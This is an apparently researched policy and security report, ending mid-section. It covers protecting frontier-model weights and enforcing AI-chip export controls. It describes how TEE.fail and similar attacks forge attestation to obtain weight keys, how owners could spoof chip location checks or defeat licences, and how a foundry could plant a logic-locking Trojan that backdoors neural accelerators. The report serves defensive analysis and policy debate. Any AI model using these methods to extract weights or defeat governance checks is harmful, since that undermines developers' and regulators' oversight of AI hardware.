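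WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it recovered the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

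Both attacks applied to an older generation of memory, but a few weeks later the WireTap team showed with TEE.fail that newer servers were vulnerable too. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues. TEE.fail cost less than a hundredth of that. Companies that sold services based on TEEs had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a laboratory, and defenders of logic locking had made much the same argument about laser probing.

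TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system. The machine's owner or a cloud company's administrator can get that control, and TEEs are meant to keep such people out.

### One processor's key and any GPU

TEE.fail shows how to pass NVIDIA's confidential computing check while running work on a GPU outside any TEE, without breaking into a GPU. The researchers extracted a provisioning key from an Intel processor that Intel's own service rated as fully trusted and up to date, and used it to sign attestation reports for machines with no protection. They also found that they could present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as though it belonged to another. Together, these let them pass the check, which they demonstrated on two applications built with the dstack toolkit, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model.

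For model weights, the damage would occur at step 5, when the key service releases the weight key after receiving a valid signature from a genuine Intel processor and a valid report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU. If the processor's signature is forged, the key goes to an ordinary machine whose owner can copy everything. Nobody has published such a theft of a frontier model, and a careful key service would check more than the signature and the report. But confidential computing is useful to a developer because it lets them trust a machine without seeing it, and the experiment covered that part.

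The forger can buy a server with a suitable processor, extract its key at home and sign reports for any number of fake machines, without access to the machine the developer meant to use. Unlike most locked chips, each Intel processor has its own key, but if a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, one broken processor is enough to forge reports until Intel identifies and revokes it.

Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend that the verifier accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings, or at least require evidence of where the hardware is. Several blockchain services that rely on TEEs are adopting such checks. The checks block an attacker who buys a server on the open market, but not an insider in the approved building. The team also extracted secrets other than attestation keys. They took one node's private key directly out of a running enclave on a blockchain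 network and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also took signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors. A weight key in a virtual machine's memory would be the same kind of target.

### What the vendors promise

Intel and AMD responded that they don't claim their products stop these attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position on physical interposers. For the same reason, AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) or in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to the Battering RAM researchers. Existing processors may not be fixable anyway. Intel indicated to the TEE.fail team that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so only new hardware would help.

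The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the vendors' defence, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". But the vendors' defence has some merit. AMD had published the exclusion in a technical paper before the attacks, and a TEE that stops a hacked operating system or a curious remote administrator is useful even if it fails against someone with physical access. In a well-guarded data centre, guards can stop an attacker from installing an interposer.

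That defence fails when the attacker controls the building. An NVIDIA reference design is meant to let frontier developers install their models on a customer's premises while keeping "exclusive control of model weights". The customer owns the server, employs the technicians and has unlimited time. The design depends on a TEE in the main processor, and the makers of those processors say their protection does not cover an owner who attaches a device to the memory bus. A developer who reads only NVIDIA's description could easily believe that it does.

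### Fixes and attacks since then

Vendors sometimes fix flaws that their threat models exclude. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a flaw in its security firmware that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* states that the flaw was outside the threat model and that AMD fixed it anyway, as an extra layer of defence. AMD probably treated this flaw differently from TEE.fail because an update could fix it.

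A more worrying attack, Fabricked, needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it let a malicious cloud host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted in its threat model because the cloud company controls it, so AMD could not call the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the effect more narrowly, as a possible loss of integrity on some Zen 5 processors, and lists fixes already released or planned. Firmware updates can repair this, but a developer's key service must refuse every machine that hasn't installed them.

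Side channels are another exclusion. A TEE hides the contents of memory better than it hides how a program uses that memory, and the tool TDXRay traces this usage in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. AMD's notice, also titled *TDXRay*, classes all the tool's techniques as known and out of scope for AMD's similar product, and advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from a TEE by watching its ciphertext.

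NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends encryption to every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 and advertises up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system. The encryption should stop an attacker who only taps a wire, but the memory bus that TEE.fail tapped was encrypted too. The protection depends on whether the encryption varies from one write to the next and detects tampering, which the announcement doesn't make clear.

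### What a stronger attacker requires

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues defines five security levels for model weights by the attacker a system should withstand. As the talk *Security* summarises them, the first level covers amateurs and the third covers organised cybercriminals and insiders. The fourth covers leading state-backed groups, and the fifth covers the most capable nations when the weights are a priority target.

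RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for these two levels, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three conditions for it. The TEE must generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights. It must run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed. It must also include protection against physical attacks. Today's products can be configured to meet most of the first two conditions, but their makers explicitly decline to promise protection against physical attacks.

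*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the fifth level as about 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. The equipment for TEE.fail would cost a millionth of that budget. The standard is a first draft by a task force that includes security staff from AI companies and data centres. The task force wants developers to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029.

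The draft also describes chip problems unrelated to interposers. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's TEE, so a failure there spreads to the GPU. Current chips also can't prevent a composition attack, in which someone extracts the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator protects its own memory and the main processor doesn't have to be trusted. Another is to let the GPU run only a few large, fixed programs that someone has verified not to leak. A developer could do that without the chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated.

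### Guards and a narrow exit

The draft also requires computers with access to the weights to sit in "weight enclaves", within a network that has no connection to the outside. The rooms would follow US government standards for handling secret intelligence, with double-door entrances, shielding against radio emissions, and staff who may not enter alone. None of this requires new technology. These measures protect the machines against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models, because nobody can attach an interposer or set up a laser microscope without spending time alone with a server.

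The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave, which is meant to hold even if every other defence has failed. The draft's overview gives no figure, but over a one-megabit-per-second connection, for example, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to leave, even if the thief could use all of the capacity. Text needs much less capacity. A token takes about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 of them, so the same connection could carry nearly 60,000 tokens a second.

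The limit can't stop a short key from leaking, so it protects the weights only if no thief can get an encrypted copy of them. This is a reason to avoid storing the encrypted weights on someone else's disks, which is the usual practice in confidential computing.

Training suffers more than use because computers that train one model together exchange updates about as large as the model itself. Companies could no longer spread the work over distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted disks between buildings, but say this may make such training infeasible. They are also unsure whether encrypted long-distance lines can be secured against a state, even with two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

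RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies similar thinking to data centers that only run finished models. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a design, to check the most critical components and the protocols between the parts. A diode stops an intruder from sending commands back along an outgoing line or pulling data out through an incoming one. The outgoing line has to stay open, though, so that the model's answers can leave.

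RAND thinks companies could build such centres now with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. The planned centres would run fixed software, limit connections and restrict physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not expect them to suit general use.

### The secure weight module

The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues describe in their July 2026 agenda would move much of this protection into the device. In a TEE, dozens of hardware and software components have to work correctly, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Its hardware could perform only a small set of operations, chiefly running the model on an input.

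The chip would hold the weights in write-once memory. It would keep inputs, intermediate results and answers in a separate memory, connected to the first only by fixed paths, so no command could copy a weight into the memory that holds the answers. A second, independent circuit would watch for invalid operations. Because the chip would do so little, engineers might be able to prove its main security properties mathematically, which is impractical for a GPU with billions of transistors. A minimal interface would also address composition attacks more directly than auditing approved programs, because attackers would have few operations to combine.

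Single-purpose hardware is also hard to repair. Intel can't update the memory encryption in its existing processors, and a module with its security rules in fixed circuits could have the same problem if a researcher found a mistake in them. Gekker and colleagues want the device to accept firmware updates and new keys without weakening attestation, but each of these features adds to the interface that the design is meant to keep small. They also point out that the hardware vendor controls the keys by default in today's TEEs, and that the module may need a different arrangement.

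The closest existing devices are the hardware modules in which banks keep cryptographic keys. Those contain fairly simple chips, whereas a weight module would have to enclose something like a complete AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant case. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. The target is a performance loss of less than 10%.

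Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation. To limit it, the agenda proposes returning only the few most likely next words instead of the probabilities of all possible next words, hiding the model's reasoning, adding small random errors, and watching for suspicious series of questions. Nobody can yet prove a limit on how much such an interface would leak. A module designed without considering this leakage would resemble a logic lock proven secure against only some attackers.

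| Protection | Status in late 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | On sale | Keeps the host's software away from the weights |
| Guarded, shielded rooms | In use for government secrets | Keep people with instruments away from the hardware |
| Limit on outgoing data | Requirement in a draft standard | Slows the theft of a whole model after other defences fail |
| Secure inference data centre | Design, with proven components | One-way links and proofs about the connections between parts |
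| Secure weight module | Proposal, probably several years from production | A tamper-resistant case and an interface with no command for exporting weights |

The protections in the middle three rows are part of a building, so they don't cover a model that a developer ships to a customer or to a small internet provider near users. For those installations, a developer today must either accept that a $1,000 device can extract the keys from the GPU's supporting processor or not send the weights at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's security levels to the know-how behind models, warn that the top levels can also require restrictions on remote work and travel, and years of preparation. A company that wants to meet those levels for a model it expects to train in 2028 would have to start on the buildings well before it knew whether the model needed them.

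## What do the broken schemes imply for on-chip governance?

On-chip governance mechanisms have to work against the same customer who endangers a developer's weights, one who owns the server and has unlimited time with it. These mechanisms are functions in an AI chip that limit or report its use, for example by stopping the chip when a licence runs out or by showing which country it is in. Governments want them mainly to enforce export controls. The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

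Chip security has mostly protected a device's user from outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that in on-chip governance the user may be the attacker. Designers of logic locks have assumed this since 2008, and one of them, Anti-SAT co-designer Ankur Srivastava, contributed to the paper. In both fields the attacker holds the chip indefinitely, can buy more to take apart, and profits from disabling a check.

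The smuggler has a narrower goal than the design thief, though, and a clean netlist is of little use to him. Even if he knows exactly where the licence circuit is, his chips still contain it, and only a few foundries could make new ones without it. He has to defeat the check in each chip or find a software flaw that works on all of them. Of the protections that locking schemes are meant to provide, on-chip governance needs only the one against unauthorised activation.

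Chip owners differ in how hard they will try to defeat on-chip controls. O'Gara and colleagues classify them using a scale from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues. "Minimally adversarial" owners spend little on attacks and are very afraid of discovery. "Covertly adversarial" owners will spend a lot but still don't want to be caught. "Openly adversarial" owners spend heavily and don't care whether they are caught. A cloud company in an allied country probably belongs in one of the first two groups, and a military laboratory using smuggled chips in the third.

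### A restriction that customers removed

NVIDIA tried a restriction of this kind in 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. In February, it announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said that a secure handshake between the driver software, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

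Within three weeks of the launch, NVIDIA itself released a test driver that lifted the limit on some computers, because it had left in code meant for internal development. In May it extended a revised limiter to other cards in the range, and by the autumn mining programs had recovered about 70% of full speed on them. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole internal data from NVIDIA and demanded that it remove the limiter. That May, the mining company NiceHash released a program that ran at full speed on nearly all the restricted cards. Ethereum gave up mining in September 2022, which made the limit irrelevant.

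The handshake kept outsiders' drivers from disabling the limiter, but the cards accepted NVIDIA's own driver because it was genuine. The limiter also had to recognise one particular calculation, and the miners controlled how their programs carried it out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar weakness in proposals for chips that would distinguish AI work from other work, because an operator can add irrelevant computation or spread the job over several data centres. Once a mining program got past the limit, anybody could download it, and a miner risked nothing by using it.

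The limiter had some use, because it was meant to influence who bought cards during a shortage, and the revised version took about a year to fail completely. An export control has to last longer, because a smuggled AI chip stays useful for several years.

### Licences that run out

The main proposals for AI chips depend on different secrets, and also on parts that can be public as long as nobody alters them:

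| Proposal | What it does | What must stay secret | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stops or slows a chip when its licence is used up | The licence provider's signing key, which is not in the chip | The chip's meter, its identity number and the part that slows it |
| Embedded off-switches | Repeat the licence check at thousands of places in the chip | The same signing key | Most of the switches |
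| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Check the chip's work against rules that can change | The device's own signing key, and the keys that authorise new rules | The sealed case and the processor that applies the rules |
| Location verification | Times a chip's answers to servers in known places | Each chip's own signing key | The servers' clocks |

In offline licensing, the chip checks the licence itself, without a network connection. A licence is a short message that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. The provider signs it with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. A meter then counts the work. James Petrie, whose 2024 design O'Gara and colleagues follow, prefers to count clock cycles, which are easy to measure and hard to falsify. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use about 4.4 quadrillion cycles in thirty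 days. When the meter reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads a new licence.

The published design blocks three ways of cheating. The signature stops an owner from forging licences. Each licence has a higher number than the last, so the chip can reject one it has already used. Each licence also names a single chip, so an owner can't use it on others. These defences rely on nobody being able to tamper with the memory that stores the public key, the chip's identity number and the number of the last licence. O'Gara and colleagues say an attacker might still target the meter or the part that slows the chip, or act while the power is off.

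Licensing has an advantage over logic locking, because an attacker who read every bit of a licensed chip's memory still could not sign licences. The signing key is never on the chip. EPIC's corrected protocol had the same advantage. But this does not stop an attacker who can change what the chip stores or bypass the meter, and anti-tamper engineers would have to prevent that.

The provider's signing key is now the shared secret, since anyone who stole it could license every chip. A provider can protect one key in a guarded building far more easily than a chip designer can protect a key in a million customers' hands. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest researching licences that several parties issue jointly, mainly so that several countries could share control.

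Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its server processors, under the name Intel On Demand. This shows that licensing can work as a product, but it is weaker evidence that licensing can withstand attackers, because a customer who wants the function can pay for it.

A chip without a licence also has to lose something its owner needs. O'Gara and colleagues say it might lose all its capabilities or only one, such as fast memory transfers. A mild restriction would disrupt fewer honest customers if the system made a mistake, but a smuggled chip that ran at, say, 80% of its speed would still be worth buying, just as a chip with a point-function lock is still useful with the wrong key. Licence size involves a similar trade-off. Smaller licences make a stolen chip stop sooner, but honest owners have to renew them more often, across as many as hundreds of thousands of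 chips.

### Thousands of switches, or one sealed box

If a licence check has a single output, an attacker could remove it much as attackers removed SARLock and Anti-SAT. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work, and the block doesn't need to store a record of used licences.

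Repeating the block across the chip would force someone with laboratory instruments to alter a great many places on every chip. But a mistake in the block's design would be in every copy, so Petrie suggests mixing in blocks of other designs. The evidence so far is the designer's own analysis of possible attacks, and in logic locking, the first outside team often found flaws in that kind of analysis.

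FlexHEG, which Petrie proposed with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, is more ambitious. It would put a separate "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator, inside a case that detects tampering. The processor would monitor the accelerator's work and enforce rules, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. It could also report that the owner had complied without revealing the model or the data. The designers want all of it to be open source, with rules that can be updated.

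Publishing the design is a good sign, since SCONE and STREAMLOCK both depended in part on attackers not knowing how the designers had made their choices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the sealed case may be a particular problem for AI accelerators because they need so much cooling. The updates are also a risk, because whoever can authorise new rules can also authorise weak ones. NVIDIA did roughly that by accident when its test driver weakened the hash-rate limiter.

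One proposal would cap how many chips may work together by having each chip refuse to communicate with more than a set number of others. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, so an attacker would need to break only enough chips to carry the traffic. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the cap further, even without tampering. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to weaken licences and location checks less, since those apply to each chip separately.

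### Locating a chip by timing its answers

Location verification doesn't try to stop a chip from working. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer takes t milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

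d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres

away, where the division by two accounts for the return trip. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there receives an answer in 5 milliseconds. The chip is within 750 kilometres, which rules out China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A chip's country is harder to verify near a border. If a server in Hanoi received an answer in one millisecond, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres, but that range includes part of China. Several servers in different directions can narrow the area. Satellite signals might narrow it further, but the chip's owner would need an antenna.

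*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that companies could probably add location checks fairly cheaply through software alone. IAPS considers these checks harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise. A software-only method matters because factories are already producing large numbers of chips with no governance mechanism, and new hardware takes years to reach the market.

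O'Gara and colleagues divide the known attacks into those on the timing, on the servers and on the chip. An owner can easily delay an answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as suspicious. Making a chip look closer is more useful to a smuggler. A private cable or satellite link can be faster than the ordinary internet, so it could mislead a regulator who estimated distance from typical internet speeds. Because no link is faster than light, a regulator who relied on the formula above could not be misled this way, though the estimate would be less precise. Taking many measurements from many servers would also make it harder to keep up a false position, or to fool the system by corrupting one server.

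Chip owners could attack on-chip governance the way locking has already been attacked, by reading a secret key out of the chip. An owner who can read a chip's private key can load it into another device placed where the chip is supposed to be. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the method works only if owners can't read the keys. The laser experiments and the 2025 extraction of attestation keys from server processors both give reason to doubt that this condition holds. But each key identifies only one chip, so a smuggler would have to extract a key for every chip they wanted to hide.

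Location checks also conflict with protecting weights, because a chip must be reachable over a network to respond, while the strictest designs for guarding a frontier model put it in rooms with no outside connection. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict as an unsolved problem. Offline licences avoid it because someone can carry them into the room.

### What it costs to cheat on many chips

A smuggler's expense per chip is roughly

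F / N + c,

where F is the one-time cost of developing a method, N is the number of chips and c is the cost of applying the method to each. The hash-rate limiter failed because miners had a large N and a c of almost nothing.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million (about $37,500 each), to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The table applies two hypothetical methods to a shipment of that size. The $20,000 figure comes from the estimate for reading a key from a 28-nanometre chip with a rented laser microscope. Reading one from a modern accelerator would probably cost more.

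| Method | One-time cost | Cost for each chip | Total per chip | Share of the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that works on every chip | $2 million | Almost nothing | $250 | Under 1% |
| Physical work on each chip | $2 million | $20,000 | $20,250 | 54% |

At one working day per chip, one microscope would also need about 32 years to process 8,000 chips. A mechanism that an expert can defeat in a laboratory may therefore still hinder smuggling, as long as the expert has to start again with each chip. But a thief who wants model weights needs to defeat it on only one chip.

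Smuggling is similarly easier to detect when more chips are stolen. Suppose a smuggler can make each stolen chip give a convincing false answer 99% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 chips in a shipment succeed is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a false answer produced by the same software on every chip would probably work for all of them or none. Chips that haven't been stolen also fail to answer when they break or lose their connection, so investigators can treat a missing reply as a lead but not as proof of smuggling.

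CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks location checks can provide leads on smuggling. Its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips* in October 2026, and Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about it. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what share of the total that is. Feldgoise says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, can't expect to stop all smuggling but can find and disrupt the large rings.

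CSET judged five kinds of check by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

- Physical inspections met all four criteria.
- Inspections by mail, inspections by video and inventory software fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.
- Of the methods that locate a chip remotely, only timed signals met all four. Methods that rely on GPS or on the networks a chip connects to did not.

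The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, inspections and timed signals. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed signals and wants inspections to follow when a signal looks wrong. The extra expense would deter some smugglers, but he says nobody can know how many.

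Knowing where a chip is may also not be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving a US company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location would be correct in both cases, so checks on who rents the chip are needed too. This doesn't weaken the case for catching chips that have been physically moved to China.

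### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version that month. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence their chips won't reach the Chinese military.

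The committee text orders the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those in the 2025 version:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Companies must report signs of diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
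| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce must then require the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Yes | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore take about four years, if they come at all. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the deadlines are upper limits and that Commerce could move faster. One year seems long enough for the basic checks. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several that companies or officials could put in place in about that time.

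The definition of a mechanism is broad enough to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and its examples include "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand, and adds that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The broad definition also allows methods that CSET found insecure, such as inventory software. However, the reporting rule covers attempts to disable, spoof or circumvent a mechanism, so its drafters expected owners to try to defeat it.

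The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill that March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

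Both statements could be accurate, because a company can add a location signal to a chip without knowing whether an owner could falsify it. "Untested" is the fairest part of the association's complaint, and outside researchers could test the signal by attacking a trial version before Commerce relies on it.

NVIDIA has since acted on its own, announcing Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On November 30, 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use the software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the software can track processors for US government audits. That does not establish whether it can detect tampering by a chip's owner, and NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

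In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the act into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, together with two other measures on chip exports. China protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances are good. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, and the deadlines and definitions above could still change.

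Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would shift the law from locating chips to switching them off.

### Backdoors and misuse

NVIDIA objected to that idea in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained such functions. NVIDIA argued that a built-in way to disable or control a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s.

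The Clipper Chip encrypted phone calls but gave the police a way to decrypt them. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison between Clipper and location checks because a location check decrypts nothing. That narrow point is correct, since a chip can sign an answer to a timing signal without access to the customer's data. A well-designed check would also give an intruder little to use.

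The Clipper chip had another flaw that is more relevant to governance. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a device's owner could keep the encryption and defeat the police access. Each message had to carry a field that identified the key, but the receiving chip tested that field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so roughly 65,000 tries were enough to find a false field that passed. The designers had protected a strong cipher with a weak check, as some designers of logic locks did later.

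The worry about backdoors applies more strongly to off-switches. Someone who stole a licence provider's signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and someone who blocked the provider from issuing licences could eventually stop lawful data centres. Offline licences reduce the danger somewhat, because the chip needs no remote connection through which an outsider could shut it down at once. A longer licence gives the owner more time to deal with a failure, but it also lets a stolen chip run for longer.

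Governments could also misuse the mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information about chips, or too much power to restrict them, could spy on companies and hold back legitimate work. The CAIS Action Fund responds that under the Chip Security Act, companies keep the location data and notify officials only when there is credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March 2026 text weakens that reassurance. Rehman points to a clause that would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, and wants the record to be compulsory.

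Foreign buyers may also trust American chips less if Washington can track them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which questions whether technical controls can replace enforcement by officials. O'Gara and colleagues see a possible benefit for these buyers, because regulators who could rely on location reports would have less reason to extend export controls to countries suspected only of passing chips on. Buyers in those countries would be accepting location checks in exchange for being allowed to buy the chips, so they would have an interest in the checks working.

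## Can an untrusted supply chain make chips that keep weights secret?

A foundry can't read model weights from the design of an ordinary AI accelerator, because the circuits are the same whichever model the chip will run. But it can alter the chip to make the weights easier to steal later. This kind of alteration, called a hardware Trojan, usually has a trigger that responds to a rare condition and a payload that does the damage. To expose weights, the payload might send the decryption key to an output, make the chip's keys easy to guess, or disable the check that keeps one program out of another's memory.

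Working from the design of the random number generator in Intel's processors, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could weaken it by changing only the doping of some transistors, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The attacker could choose how many bits of the generator's 128-bit keys were unpredictable. With 32 such bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible keys, which a computer can try very quickly. By their analysis, the altered generator would still pass its built-in self-test. Having a chip generate its own key is otherwise a good defence against key theft, but the key is only as safe as the chip's source of randomness.

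### Does locking keep Trojans out?

Besides hiding where a Trojan would do the most harm, a lock is supposed to stop a saboteur from setting a reliable trigger, because he can't predict the signals on wires that the secret key affects. *TAAL* argues that he can build the trigger from wires the key doesn't affect. There are always some, because the chip's inputs come from outside and don't depend on the key. In a locked multiplier of 2,416 gates, the 128 key gates affected about three-quarters of the wires, leaving 1,335 for the trigger.

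The lock also gives the saboteur an obvious target, the wires that carry the key from its memory to the key gates. In the simplest version of the attack, the Trojan connects those wires to the chip's outputs when triggered. The foundry waits for the designer to activate the chips, gets hold of one and triggers the Trojan. Tamper-proof memory doesn't prevent this, because the chip itself has to read the key. Two other versions make the leak less conspicuous or get around key gates that interfere with one another.

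Factory tests are unlikely to find such a Trojan. They apply a fixed list of inputs to look for manufacturing defects, and the foundry knows the list. In a tiny example with five inputs, the seven test inputs would miss 372 of the 560 possible triggers with four conditions each. For the multiplier, the tests would miss about 1.8 trillion of 2.1 trillion possible triggers. These are counts of possible Trojans in small circuits, and the *TAAL* team did not manufacture a tampered chip. The counts matter only to a defender who hopes to set off the Trojan by testing. Someone who compares the chip with its drawings under a microscope needs to find one set of extra gates, however many triggers the saboteur had to choose from.

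The same attack would apply to a chip that protects weights, because the attack doesn't depend on what the key is for. Such a chip has to hold a decryption key somewhere, and a saboteur with the layout can look for it.

### A backdoor made from the wrong key

A foundry can even use the lock itself as a Trojan. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, consider a foundry that makes surplus copies of a locked accelerator and activates them with a carefully chosen wrong key. The chips run neural networks almost normally but fail on one kind of input. For example, a face-recognition system might mistake one particular person for somebody else.

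Under a point-function lock, each wrong key causes errors on very few inputs, so the attacker looks for a wrong key whose errors fall on a feature that matters for the target category and rarely appears in others. Xu and colleagues find this key by training it as if it were one of the network's weights. On the largest accelerator they tested, it lowered accuracy by 74% on the target category and by an average of 1.7% on the others. Other researchers later used a similar method to recover the keys of locked neural networks.

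A buyer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss this. If those figures are percentage points and the task has 100 equally common categories, the average falls by only about 2.4 points. Testing each category separately would reveal the problem.

The attacker in this study can't retrain the model, so the trigger has to be a category the network already recognises. The attacker also needs a working chip to query. A delivery protocol like EPIC's should prevent the attack on chips built as designed, but inspecting the chip would not help, because every gate matches the design. The study concerns sabotage, not theft, so a backdoored accelerator of this kind wouldn't reveal its weights. The study is still strong evidence against the claim that locking keeps Trojans out.

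### Comparing the chip with its drawings

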